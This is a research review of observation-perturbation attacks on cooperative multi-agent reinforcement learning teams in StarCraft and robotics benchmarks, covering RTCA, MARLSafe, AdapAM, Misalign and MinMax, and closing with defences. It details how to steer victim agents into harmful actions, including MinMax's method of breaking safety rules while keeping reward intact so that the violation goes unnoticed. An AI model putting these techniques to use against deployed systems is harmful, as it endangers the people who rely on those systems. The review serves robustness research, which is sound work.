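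An attacker's point of access also affects what it can change. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish intercepting data on its way to an agent from spoofing a sensor such as GPS. An interceptor can read and rewrite individual numbers, as the original attack requires. A spoofer may have to add false readings without seeing the true ones. d-JSMA could not work that way because it starts from the true observation.

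### RTCA: one victim at a time, within 0.1

*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduced RTCA, an attack that limits perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and can choose a different victim at every step. Like the original attack, it first selects a harmful action and then alters the victim's observation to induce it.

RTCA chooses the victim and the action together using differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate answers. Each of the 400 candidates is a victim paired with an action, or two such pairs when the attack has two victims. To make a new candidate, the algorithm takes one at random, adds half the difference between two others, and mixes the result with an existing candidate. It keeps the new candidate or the existing one, whichever has the lower estimated team value, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.

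The search is more elaborate than an attack on one victim requires. On 2s3z, five agents with eleven actions each give only 55 combinations, so the attacker could check them all. With one victim, how well RTCA chooses therefore depends mainly on the team value it uses to compare combinations.

That value comes from a separate network, which takes in the full state *s* and the joint action *u*. RTCA trains it on battles in which the finished team sometimes acts at random, moving its estimate towards

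$$R + \gamma\, \tilde{Q}(s', u')$$

where *u′* is the joint action the team actually takes next. This is the Sarsa learning rule. Ordinary Q-learning would use the best next action instead, which assumes perfect play from then on. The random actions also give the network more examples of mistakes than a competent team would normally produce.

This corrects part of the problem with QMIX's own values, but the estimate still assumes that the team returns to mostly normal play. RTCA therefore looks for the most harmful single mistake, whereas OW learns a whole sequence of harmful actions. In the 2s3z tests, replacing the new network with QMIX's mixing network did not change the team's win rates of 52% with one victim and 10% with two. The new network made the attack more effective on a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots (3s5z), where the QMIX team won 32% of games with one victim, compared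 with 48% when RTCA used the mixing network.

To induce the action, RTCA takes one FGSM step that makes the target *t* more probable and the victim's normal action *z* less probable. If the probabilities come from Q-values by the usual exponential formula, the denominators cancel:

$$\log p(t) - \log p(z) = Q_t - Q_z$$

The step therefore works directly on the gap between the two actions, which it-FGSM did not do. However, RTCA still takes only one step, and another action may end up ranked above both.

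The tests compared RTCA with four alternatives. One added random noise, and another used ordinary FGSM. ATLA trains a policy to output false observations directly, while PA-AD uses two steps, like the original attack. QMIX teams, which won 90–97% of their battles without an attack, had these win rates:

| Map | Victims per step | Random noise | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
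| 2s3z | 1 of 5 | 100% | 65% | 97% | 87% | 52% |
| 2s3z | 2 of 5 | 94% | 13% | 93% | 10% | 10% |
| 8m | 1 of 8 | 100% | 90% | 97% | 77% | 84% |
| 8m | 2 of 8 | 90% | 42% | 100% | 52% | 29% |
| 3s5z | 1 of 8 | 94% | 65% | 84% | 65% | 32% |
| 3s5z | 2 of 8 | 94% | 13% | 81% | 10% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 1 of 9 | 90% | 61% | 94% | 48% | 35% |
| 3s6z | 2 of 9 | 90% | 6% | 74% | 16% | 6% |

Small, deliberate changes clearly do harm. On 2s3z, RTCA with one victim nearly halved the win rate, while random noise within the same limit had no measurable effect. The comparison isn't quite equal, since uniform noise moves a feature by only 0.05 on average and FGSM can use the full 0.1, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 48-point difference.

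ATLA did little better than noise on most maps, which supports splitting the attack into two steps.

Each result comes from 32 battles, although many of the printed percentages fit 31 better. With so few battles, a measured win rate of 52% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 68%. With one victim on 2s3z, RTCA's lead over FGSM is about four battles and could easily be chance. Its lead over PA-AD there is about eleven battles, which is much harder to explain by chance.

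However, PA-AD was at a disadvantage because it and the other attacks were given a random victim at each step, while RTCA chose its own. With five agents, the chance of drawing the same victim ten times in a row is about one in two million. A learned attacker therefore could not make one Stalker leave the battle and stay away, as the original attack did. RTCA could keep the same victim, but it evaluates each step separately and doesn't plan the sequence of steps needed to lead a unit out of the battle.

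RTCA differs from the original attack in its perturbation limit, its choice of victim and its planning, so the 52% does not show how the original attack would perform with smaller perturbations. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does not compare RTCA with the original attack. RTCA also needs access to every agent's observations, although it changes only one agent's at a time, so an intruder confined to one machine, as Lin and colleagues imagined, could not carry it out.

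The 2020 experiments provide some evidence about attacks on a fixed Stalker under an L-infinity limit. At its most effective, It-FGSM changed features by about 0.21 on average, so its limit must have been at least that high, more than twice RTCA's limit of 0.1. The team still won 7.33% of its battles. A better method might do more damage at 0.1, but this result gives no reason to expect the win rate to stay at zero.

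### MARLSafe: a limit of 0.05, probably on every agent

Guo and colleagues, whose traitor experiment set one agent's actions directly, also tested false observations. Their 2022 testing framework, MARLSafe, uses a single FGSM step of 0.05 to lower the network's score for its best action. The attack has no target action and does not consider which mistakes would hurt the team. They tried it on teams trained with QMIX and with MAPPO, which learns action probabilities directly and uses a central "critic" network during training to judge how well the team is doing. The results, again from 32 battles each, were:

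| Map | Team | Win rate before | Win rate under attack | Team reward under attack | Enemies killed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 11.85 | 1.69 of 5 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 17.91 | 4.25 of 5 |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 9.76 | 5.53 of 11 |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 14.62 | 8.66 of 11 |

The text of the paper puts both methods below 15%, but its own figures for MAPPO contradict that.

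On 2s3z, the QMIX team did far worse in Guo and colleagues' tests than in the RTCA tests with one victim, even though the perturbation limit was half as large and the attack was simpler. This is probably because more agents were perturbed. Guo and colleagues do not state how many, but they refer to "the observation of agents" and describe replays in which the agents fight on but act chaotically and fail to cooperate, which suggests that they perturbed the whole team.

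Chen and colleagues (2025) likewise describe MARLSafe as an attack on all agents. Their description is imperfect evidence, because they also call its perturbations random, and their own version changed some features by more than 0.3. But the RTCA tests also suggest that MARLSafe attacked more than one agent. On 2s3z, FGSM at 0.1 left the QMIX team with a 65% win rate with one victim per step and 13% with two. A fall to 9.4% at half that limit would be surprising with a single victim and much less so with five.

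If all five agents were victims, the MARLSafe result is strong evidence that QMIX teams are sensitive to small errors in their observations. But it does little to show whether deceiving one agent is enough to defeat the team, because the team could lose through modest mistakes by all five.

### Why MAPPO held up better than QMIX

MAPPO's advantage is too large to be luck in the battles. On 2s3z, it won about 21 of 32, compared with three for QMIX, and on 11m it won ten while QMIX won none. But a QMIX team from another training run might be more robust than the one Guo and colleagues tested.

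They infer that the robustness comes from training, because the networks the agents use in battle have the same structure under both methods. They suggest that the central network, QMIX's mixing network or MAPPO's critic, may play an important part, but they did not test this. The two methods also differ in what each agent's outputs mean and how training adjusts them, so the central network is only one possible explanation.

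The outputs may matter more. If most of a Q-value is reward that the team will earn whichever action the unit takes, the best action may score only slightly higher than the second-best, and a small perturbation can reverse their order. MAPPO does not need to estimate that shared reward in each action's score. Its training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected, which can make the preferred action far more probable than the others.

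Another possibility is that MAPPO relies less on its observations. *SMACv2* reported that MAPPO agents can do as well on 2s3z with only the time step and their own identity. A slightly wrong distance would hardly affect a team that has memorised a sequence of moves. But the SMACv2 agents had to play that way because they received nothing else. Guo and colleagues did not test which features their teams used, and their agents may have learned differently.

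A less convincing explanation is that the attack suits QMIX better. MARLSafe lowers the score of the best action without accounting for its lead over the alternatives. This should waste part of the perturbation budget on features that move every Q-value together, which, if anything, should have protected QMIX.

Unlike FGSM, the attack by Andam and colleagues doesn't use the agents' networks. It alters observations so that the agents' views of the situation disagree. On StarCraft maps, it tended to hurt QMIX more than MAPPO at the larger perturbation limits. In a foraging game, where agents collect food scattered on a grid, the two methods did almost equally badly. So the difference on StarCraft does not depend on FGSM, but it may not extend to other tasks.

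MAPPO lost its advantage in Guo and colleagues' traitor tests, winning no battles on either map. MAPPO agents seem harder to deceive with small changes to their observations, but their teams are no better at winning once one member acts against them.

### Tests that vary the limit

The direct test would repeat the original attack on a single Stalker with progressively lower L-infinity limits. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* came close in 2026 by reusing the single Stalker on 2s3z. It gives L2 limits for its Atari, robot-control and football tests but none for the StarCraft test.

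Andam and colleagues varied the L-infinity limit on StarCraft, mostly while attacking every agent. When they attacked only some agents, their method stayed strong as long as it reached at least half of the team. On the map with ten Marines against eleven, they also attacked three Marines with a fixed pattern of changes, choosing the three either at random or by how well the other agents' observations predicted theirs. Compared with random choice, the second method cut the team's reward by a further 8 percentage points at a limit of 0.05, 10 at 0.09 and 4 at 0.15. On MMM2, a map with a mixed army, choosing three victims this way helped only at 0.15.

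*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the two factors more cleanly by varying both the perturbation limit and the number of compromised agents. Its agents each control some of the joints of a simulated running robot. Raising the limit had little consistent effect on reward, especially above 0.04. Compromising more agents, particularly going from one to three, had a clearer effect on the safety cost, a penalty for breaking the task's safety rules.

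One plausible reason is that the perturbation limit determines how reliably the attacker can steer a victim, while the number and importance of the victims determine how much harm the attacker can do once it has full control. Beyond a certain point, raising the limit adds little control. In StarCraft, directly controlling one Stalker was enough to defeat the team on 2s3z but not the larger team on 1c3s5z, so a larger perturbation would not have defeated the larger team either.

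## Later comparisons on other maps and with less knowledge of the team

None of the later studies that compare their own attacks with the original is an exact rerun, which would use 2s3z, a QMIX team trained in the same way, one Stalker as the victim and the same settings for both steps. An exact rerun would show how much of the fall from about 99% to 0% was due to luck in training one team and one saboteur. Lin and colleagues gave no link to code and left out some settings, such as the largest step d-JSMA may take, so anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone has to guess part of the setup.

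Two later studies instead ran their own versions of the original attack as a baseline for a new method. A reimplementation that does a lot of damage is good evidence that other researchers can make the idea work, but a weak result could be due to the idea, the new map, the new team or the effort that went into the baseline. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that training settings alone, such as learning rates and whether agents share weights, can substantially change a team's robustness. Two QMIX teams that both win 99% of their battles may therefore differ in how easy they are to fool.

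Other studies share only the idea that a few bad agents can make a team fail. Liu and colleagues, for example, controlled one agent's actions and lowered team reward by 33% to 89.6% across three environments. Such results support the claim that teams are generally vulnerable, but the studies did not test d-JSMA or optimised worst.

### AdapAM: a new victim at every step

Chen and colleagues designed AdapAM for an attacker who cannot see the agents' weights. Lin and colleagues had suggested that such an attacker could attack a replica of the victim, but they did not test this. AdapAM builds a replica of every agent on the team and chooses a new victim and target action at each step.

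One network receives the full state of the battle and picks the victim, then a second receives the state and the victim's identity and picks the target action. On the map 1c3s5z, nine agents with fifteen actions each give 135 combinations, but neither network compares more than fifteen options.

Both networks learn through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that gives the attacker a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so that it does not settle on one too early. After a step with team reward *R*, the attacker's estimate of its choice moves towards

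$$-R + \gamma\Big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s', i', t') - \alpha \log \pi(i', t' \mid s')\Big]$$

where *i′* and *t′* are the next victim and target action, π is the probability of choosing them, and α sets the size of the bonus. An improbable choice has a large negative logarithm and so earns a larger bonus.

In the printed algorithm, AdapAM perturbs the victim's observation during this training and lets the victim act on it. The attacker then learns from the resulting reward, whether or not the victim took the target action, so it gets little reward for targeting a very harmful action that the perturbation seldom induces. AdapAM therefore learns to prefer inducible actions without the penalty that OWR added for that purpose.

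AdapAM computes perturbations using gradients from the replicas, which it trains by generative adversarial imitation learning. For each agent, one network imitates the agent's choices while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's observation-action pairs from the real agent's. The imitator improves by producing pairs that the discriminator classifies as real. AdapAM then runs the Carlini–Wagner search on the replica to find a small change to the observation that makes the target action score as high as the highest-scoring alternative, and feeds the altered observation to the real agent.

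Chen and colleagues write that this search can mislead an agent 100% of the time. That figure can hold only for the replica, which supplied the gradients. Their formula stops raising the target action's score once it ties with the best alternative, so a small error in the replica could leave the real agent's choice unchanged. The original Carlini–Wagner method has an optional margin that raises the target's score further above the others and makes a perturbation more likely to work on a different network, but the AdapAM formula omits it. The replicas also choose actions from the current observation alone, whereas QMIX agents normally use a memory of earlier steps as well. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the real victims took the target action, so the effect of these approximations is unknown.

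An attacker without the weights may still need a lot of access. According to Andam and colleagues' comparison of attack requirements, AdapAM uses the agents' observations and actions, the reward and the training environment. The original attack uses all of these plus the weights. AdapAM also needs to be able to alter any agent's observation, since it may target any of them next. An intruder with access to only one machine therefore couldn't carry out AdapAM or RTCA.

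### The original attack as a baseline

Chen and colleagues attacked QMIX teams on four SMAC maps, perturbing observations at every step. Their version of the original attack used one fixed victim. They also tested AMI, which directly controls the actions of one fixed agent; AMCA, which picks victims by differential evolution, as RTCA does; and a version of MARLSafe that perturbs every agent. The teams won this share of their battles:

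| Map | Agents | No attack | Original attack | AMI | AMCA | AdapAM | MARLSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 32% | 25% | 17% | 0% | 6% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 43% | 36% | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 47% | 39% | 31% | 28% | 23% |

The reimplemented original attack cut the win rate by at least half on every map, even with one victim among 27 Marines. It also cut the win rate from 100% to 6% in one football scenario and to 21% in another. The vulnerability is therefore not limited to 2s3z, although the total collapse may be.

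The table is a poor guide to how much better AdapAM is as a method. AMI controls its agent completely, so it doesn't need to fool the agent's network, yet the teams still won 17–39% of their battles against it. The reimplemented original attack came within eight points of AMI on every map. If both attacks used the same victim, failed perturbations probably explain little of the original attack's shortfall, and most of it would come from being tied to one agent or from choosing actions poorly.

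Earlier results suggest that poorly chosen actions played a part. On 8m, Hu and Zhang directly controlled one fixed Marine at a few steps, and the QMIX team won almost no games. Chen and colleagues' team started at a 100% win rate and may have been stronger, but its win rates of 25% and 32% under attack are still well above the lowest that a one-victim attack has achieved on that map.

On 1c3s5z, the choice of unit could account for the whole difference, since Hu and Zhang's team there depended far more on its Colossus than on any one Stalker or Zealot. Chen and colleagues say only that the original attack targets a "default" agent. AdapAM could choose the Colossus at every step, and if it did, picking the right unit once was enough to reach 0%, without adapting during the battle. Running the fixed-victim attack on each type of unit would settle this.

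AdapAM can switch victims during a battle, so "one victim" means one at a time. On 27m_vs_30m, it could mislead each of the 27 Marines in turn. Its results on the two larger maps are therefore not evidence that a single compromised agent can defeat a team of 24 or 27.

The perturbations were probably smaller than in 2020, too. Chen and colleagues measured the largest change to any feature:

| Map | Original attack | AMCA | AdapAM | MARLSafe |
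|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 8m | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| bane_vs_bane | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Among the fixed steps tested in 2020, only those of 0.5 or more defeated the team under every target rule. If these figures are typical, the reimplementation never changed a feature by more than 0.23, which is less than half of a 0.5 step. An attacker limited to changes of that size would have to alter at least 37 features to reach the original attack's mean L1 norm of 8.33, but d-JSMA tends to change a few features by a lot. Chen and colleagues may therefore have tested a much more restricted attack than the original. AdapAM did more damage with even smaller changes, which counts in its favour, though the formula Chen and colleagues printed for the largest change leaves out the absolute value. If their code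 does the same, it ignores every feature that an attack lowered.

The MARLSafe column raises doubts about how closely the baselines follow their sources. Chen and colleagues describe MARLSafe as random noise, but Guo and colleagues used gradients and a limit of 0.05. Chen and colleagues' version changed features by about seven times that limit. If it was random, the column shows that heavy noise on every agent can do about as much harm as a carefully aimed attack on one agent at a time. If it used gradients, the description is wrong. Either way, it differs from the test that Guo and colleagues ran, and Chen and colleagues may have changed the original attack just as much when they reproduced it.

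Judging by the team's rewards, AdapAM seems to do more than turn narrow wins into losses. On 8m the team's average reward was 14.56 under the original attack and 9.57 under AdapAM. If each win earned about 20, the team averaged about 12.0 in the battles it lost to the original attack. Its overall average under AdapAM was lower than that, so AdapAM also reduced the damage the team did in losing battles. The table of results doesn't give error bars or the number of battles. The gaps of 25 and 32 points on the smaller maps are unlikely to be chance unless there were very few battles, but the five-point gap between AdapAM and MARLSafe on 27m_vs_30m could be.

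### AAT: the same map and the same victim

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports the test closest to the 2020 set-up, with a QMIX team on 2s3z and one Stalker as the victim. The original attack, d-JSMA, calculates each false observation from scratch, while the new attack, AAT, uses a transformer, a type of network that processes sequences, to produce each perturbation from the preceding states, actions and perturbations.

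AAT looks back over several periods at once, such as the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. The short window helps it change the agent's next action, and the long one helps it keep a sequence of perturbations working towards the same end. It learns from recordings of other attacks. To pick out the useful parts of those recordings, it estimates each perturbation's advantage *A*, meaning how much more it hurts the agent than would be expected in that situation, and then shrinks extreme estimates:

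$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With λ at 0.5, an advantage of 2 becomes 1, and one of 20 becomes about 1.8. The converted value can't exceed 2, so a single very wrong estimate can't dominate what AAT learns.

This approach could suit a QMIX victim, whose memory carries each false observation into later decisions, but the StarCraft test does not isolate that effect. AAT lowered reward and win rate more than each of five general-purpose attacks did.

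The paper claims an advantage over the FGSMLW baseline in reward but not in win rate. It cites Lin and colleagues for this baseline, which appears to be their FGSM variant, not d-JSMA. The paper plots the results without printing the values, so the comparison cannot provide a second estimate to compare with the 0% win rate reported in 2020. The results are averages over ten random seeds, but the paper does not specify whether these correspond to ten separately trained teams. Ten attacks on the same team would show that the attack is reliable, but would not show whether that team was unusually fragile.

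AAT's tests on Atari games show more clearly how much less effective an attack is without the agent's weights. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a Q-learning agent normally scored 19.83. FGSM lowered its score to −20.31 using the agent's own weights, but only to 18.38 using a substitute that the researchers trained separately with another algorithm. AAT lowered it to −20.96 with the weights and −18.34 with a substitute.

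So a simple gradient attack can lose nearly all its effect when transferred to another network, although a better attack need not. Attacks computed on AdapAM's replicas should transfer better than those computed on these substitutes, because the replicas imitate the real agents. But Chen and colleagues did not also run AdapAM with the agents' true weights, so their results do not show how much an attacker would gain from knowing them.

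### Misalign and Hadamard: attacks without a replica

Andam and colleagues assumed an attacker with even less knowledge, who can see the agents' observations but not their actions, rewards or weights, and so can't train a replica of them. The attack, called Misalign, is instead designed to make the agents disagree about what is happening.

The attacker first records observations and trains a network *f* to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's. Write *o*<sub>i</sub> for agent *i*'s observation, *o*<sub>−i</sub> for the others' and *n* for the number of agents. The average error is

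$$\mathcal{L}(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big\| f(o_{-i}) - o_i \big\|^2$$

When the agents see the same battle from different places, their observations are consistent and the error is low. Misalign searches for the perturbation that raises this error most within an L-infinity limit of ε, using ten gradient steps of ε/10 each. If each of five Stalkers then sees a different enemy as the weakest, they no longer focus their fire. As few as 1,000 recorded steps, or about eight full-length battles on 2s3z, were enough to train *f*.

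When every agent was perturbed, Misalign was nearly as effective as an attack with full access to the weights on 10m_vs_11m and on a map with five Zerg units on each side. On all but one map, it also beat an attack that used imitated networks at many perturbation limits. This shows that a replica is not always worth the extra knowledge needed to build it, though it doesn't mean AdapAM's replicas were bad, because the imitated networks here learned from only 5,000 steps.

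Misalign remained effective when it perturbed at least half the agents. It would weaken below that, perhaps because more pairs of agents would still agree. Five agents form ten pairs. Misleading one agent leaves six pairs in agreement, misleading two in different ways leaves three, and misleading three leaves one. When only one agent is misled, the other four can still focus their fire on the right enemy.

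The original attack makes one Stalker take a particular harmful action, such as leaving the battle, which does damage even if the other four agree about everything. A weak result for Misalign with one victim, or a strong one with five, would therefore be little evidence about the original attack. Andam and colleagues' partial attacks on StarCraft teams covered two or three of five agents, or three or seven of ten, but never one. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason for caution in generalizing from one such test to another. It found that a team that withstands noise in every agent's actions can still fail when one agent's observations are noisy.

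Their second attack, Hadamard, doesn't even read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's input, choosing patterns at right angles to one another so that the agents' errors have nothing in common. For three agents with four features each, the patterns could be:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| Agent 2 | +ε | −ε | +ε | −ε |
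| Agent 3 | +ε | +ε | −ε | −ε |

Multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. The number of perturbed features must be a power of two, so on 2s3z, which has 80 observed features, the construction would perturb 64 and leave 16 unchanged.

With only one victim, the Hadamard perturbation has no second pattern to be orthogonal to, so it becomes a fixed change of arbitrary sign. It could serve as the undirected control that the 2020 experiments lacked. Even with all agents perturbed, Hadamard had trouble beating random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps.

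Andam and colleagues attacked single agents in a foraging game. They compared choosing victims at random with choosing the agents whose observations *f* predicted best, using Hadamard patterns in both cases. In a version where all three agents must act together to collect food, using *f* to choose one victim lowered the reward by at most 4 percentage points more than random choice did. Using it to choose two lowered the reward by 33 to 58 points more. Using *f* to choose a single victim may have made little difference because any one agent can spoil a task that needs all three.

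On StarCraft the benefit of choosing was inconsistent. With five Terran units and two victims, choosing made the attack 4 points weaker at a limit of 0.05 and 19 points stronger at 0.15. With three victims it added 12 points at 0.05, 21 at 0.09 and 5 at 0.15. Much of this variation may be noise, since each figure comes from 50 battles and there is no obvious reason why a larger limit would increase the benefit with two victims but reduce it with three.

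### MinMax: allowing for teammates who compensate

A harmful action does less damage if the rest of the team can make up for it. The MinMax attack, from *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, takes this into account when it chooses target actions. Suppose a victim in a group of self-driving cars has two dangerous options, with these safety costs:

| Victim's action | Others carry on | Others compensate |
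|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 10 | 3 |
| Drift | 8 | 6 |

An attacker who assumes that the other cars will carry on as normal chooses the swerve, expecting a loss of 10, but the loss is only 3 if they brake in time. MinMax compares the values in the right-hand column and chooses the drift, which causes a loss of at least 6 whatever the other cars do.

For continuous actions, it solves

$$\max_{a_M}\; \min_{\nu}\; Q_c\big(s,\, a_M,\, a_U + \nu\big), \qquad \|\nu_j\| \le \alpha\sigma_j$$

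*Q*<sub>c</sub> estimates the future safety cost, *a*<sub>M</sub> is the victims' actions, and *a*<sub>U</sub> is the other agents' normal actions. The adjustment ν represents how the other agents compensate, and its limit depends on σ<sub>j</sub>, the usual spread of agent *j*'s actions, and on α, which the attacker sets. The attack alternates between improving the compensation and improving the victims' actions against it. It then perturbs each victim's observation until the victim's output is close to the chosen action, much as in the second step of the original attack.

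The tests did not include StarCraft, and MinMax does not try to make the team lose. It tries to break safety rules while leaving the task reward intact, so that nobody notices. In one task, six agents jointly control a simulated robotic hand. With one victim and an L-infinity limit of 0.06, the average safety costs for four training methods were:

| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Max-Cost | MinMax-R | MinMax-C |
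|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 95.4 | 106.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 41.4 | 35.3 |

Max-Cost is an older attack that maximises the predicted safety cost without allowing for compensation. MinMax-C uses the formula above, and MinMax-R replaces the predicted cost with the predicted task reward to stay inconspicuous. One of the two MinMax versions did the most damage in every row, but its lead is often small compared with the variation between runs. For MACPO, for example, the costs of 106.5 and 96.9 have standard deviations of about 35 and 29. Random noise accounts for most of the increase in cost with MACPO and HASAC-Lag, but with MAPPO-Lag only a directed attack caused any violations.

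Another test used a single compromised car at a simulated junction. The attack worked best with α between 0.04 and 0.06, in a tested range of 0 to 0.1. One would expect this if the other cars compensate, but less than a perfectly prepared opponent would.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the extra safety cost in one step, which grows with the perturbation limit and with the square of the number of victims. Going from one victim to three multiplies the bound by nine, but the actual harm need not grow nearly as fast. In the robotic-hand test, the extra cost of MinMax-C under MACPO rose from 40.4 to 63.7, a factor of about 1.6.

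In the original attack, OW needs such a formula less because it trains in full battles against the real teammates, so its rewards already reflect how those teammates compensate. Local worst doesn't learn from such battles. MinMax's idea would help most in attacks that pick actions from a team's value estimates, as local worst and RTCA do, but StarCraft agents can still only compensate for what they can see.

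### What a fixed map can test

Most of the StarCraft results come from maps where every battle starts with the same units in the same places. *SMACv2* found that on many of these maps, including 2s3z, agents that see little more than the current timestep can win a substantial share of battles by memorising their moves.

A team that played without using its observations would be immune to the original attack, since altering them would change nothing. The collapse in 2020 shows that the victim, at least, was using its observations. *SMACv2* therefore gives no reason to doubt the collapse itself.

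It does offer another explanation for why the other four agents could not recover. If they had largely memorised a plan for five, they would have kept following it after the Stalker left, and lost. The attack would then have exposed an inability to improvise, which is a different weakness from depending too closely on one another. Lin and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

Predictable battles help the attacker as well. A saboteur that learns to walk away from the enemy at the first step hardly needs to observe anything. If each battle repeats the last, an attacker could even compute a series of false observations from one recorded battle and replay them in the next, without reading the victim's true observations. The agents are also easier to imitate, because replicas only need to match them in a narrow range of situations. Results on 8m or 1c3s5z may therefore exaggerate what an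 attacker with little knowledge could do in a less predictable setting.

*SMACv2* randomises unit types and starting positions so that a memorised plan fails. Andam and colleagues used three of its maps, each with five agents a side, and Misalign still did serious damage when it perturbed the whole team. Attacks on observations evidently do not depend on a fixed setup. But every attack in these battles perturbed at least two agents, so the effect of perturbing only one on a randomised map remains untested.

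Trained teams win less often on *SMACv2*, which leaves less room for the win rate to fall, so a test there would need to rely more on the team reward and a comparison with the victim removed. The victim's unit type would also change from one battle to the next, which would show how much the result depends on the unit attacked. Neither the 2020 experiment with its single Stalker nor the test on Chen and colleagues' "default" agent can show this.

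## Training and monitoring teams against the attack

A defence can target either step of the original attack. It can aim to keep the victim's action unchanged when an attacker alters its observation, which would block the second step because the attacker could no longer induce the target action. It can also aim to keep the team effective when one member acts badly. The attacker could then still control the victim, but the harmful actions found in the first step would no longer lose the battle.

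In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed two defences that serve the second aim, but did not test them. One treats every agent as a possible adversary during training, so that its teammates learn to react to sabotage. In the other, each agent estimates its teammates' action values or rewards and uses the estimates to detect a member working against the team. Researchers have since tested versions of both, along with methods for the first aim.

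### Keeping the victim's choice unchanged

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, adapted four techniques from single-agent learning. This is a different group from the one that built MARLSafe, despite the shared surname. All four techniques address the same problem for each agent:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\tilde{o}}\;\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{o})\,Q(\tilde{o}, a)$$

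The minimum is over false observations õ within a set limit, and the maximum is over policies. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a neural network of this size, so each technique approximates it differently.

**FGSM training** adds one FGSM step to the agents' observations while they learn, and the team has to win anyway.

**Policy regularisation** adds a penalty to the QMIX loss. Leaving out the sums over agents and observations, the new loss is

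$$L_{\text{QMIX}} + \kappa \max\Big(\max_{\tilde{o}}\max_{a \neq a^*}\big[Q(\tilde{o},a) - Q(\tilde{o},a^*)\big],\; -c\Big)$$

where *a*\* is the best action on the true observation. The bracket measures how far a rival action gets ahead under a false observation. Reducing it widens the lead that d-JSMA must overcome, until the lead reaches *c*. κ sets the weight of the penalty.

**ATLA training** uses a second set of networks that output false observations and receive the negative of the team reward. The team and these networks train in turns.

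**PA-AD training** is the closest to training against the original attack. An adversarial QMIX network picks a target action for each agent, and an FGSM step pushes the agent towards that action and away from its normal one.

Guo, Liu and colleagues then tested each team against the three attacks, perturbing every agent at every step. The L-infinity limit was 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on the other maps. Win rates on two of the four maps were:

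| Map | Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | Ordinary QMIX | 100% | 5% | 90% | 2% |
| 2s3z | FGSM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 2s3z | Policy regularisation | 98% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 2s3z | ATLA | 100% | 3% | 100% | 13% |
| 2s3z | PA-AD | 100% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| 3m | Ordinary QMIX | 98% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| 3m | FGSM | 92% | 97% | 97% | 77% |
| 3m | Policy regularisation | 34% | 97% | 94% | 82% |
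| 3m | ATLA | 90% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 3m | PA-AD | 100% | 97% | 90% | 97% |

Three of the four techniques worked very well against small perturbations. PA-AD training was the most reliable, and teams trained with it won at least 90% of their games under every attack on every map. The hardened teams trained for 405,000 steps and the ordinary ones for 205,000, but longer training alone is unlikely to explain gains of 90 percentage points.

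ATLA training failed, probably because its attacker was too weak for the team to learn much from it. Guo, Liu and colleagues also report unstable gradients. The regularised team on 3m won 34% of its battles without an attack, far fewer than under attack. It had trained on perturbed observations, so unperturbed ones may have become unfamiliar.

These results do not show that the techniques would stop the original attack. The limit of 0.05 on 2s3z allows an L1 norm of at most 4.8, well below the original attack's average of 8.33. The 2s3z teams also never trained against a large change to a single feature, such as a health reading that drops by half.

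An FGSM attack computed on the hardened network is tailored to that network, but it takes only one step, and an iterative search might succeed where it fails. Guo, Liu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained PA-AD's target-picking network against each hardened team. A proper test of the original attack would retrain the target-picking network on the hardened team and then run d-JSMA with that team's weights.

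### What a guarantee would require

Practice against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation within a limit ε changes the victim's action. For every alternative action *a*, it must show that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[Q(o+\delta, a^*) - Q(o+\delta, a)\big] > 0$$

Suppose the best action leads by 0.25. With the unequal gradients from the earlier example (ten features at a rate of 1 and 86 at 0.1), an attacker can reduce that lead by up to 18.6ε, so the guarantee holds only for ε below about 0.013. A guarantee against even modest perturbations would need a much wider lead or a much less sensitive network.

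Memory makes the proof harder because a false observation enters the victim's recurrent network even when it leaves the current action unchanged. The proof for the next step must therefore cover every memory that earlier false observations could have produced.

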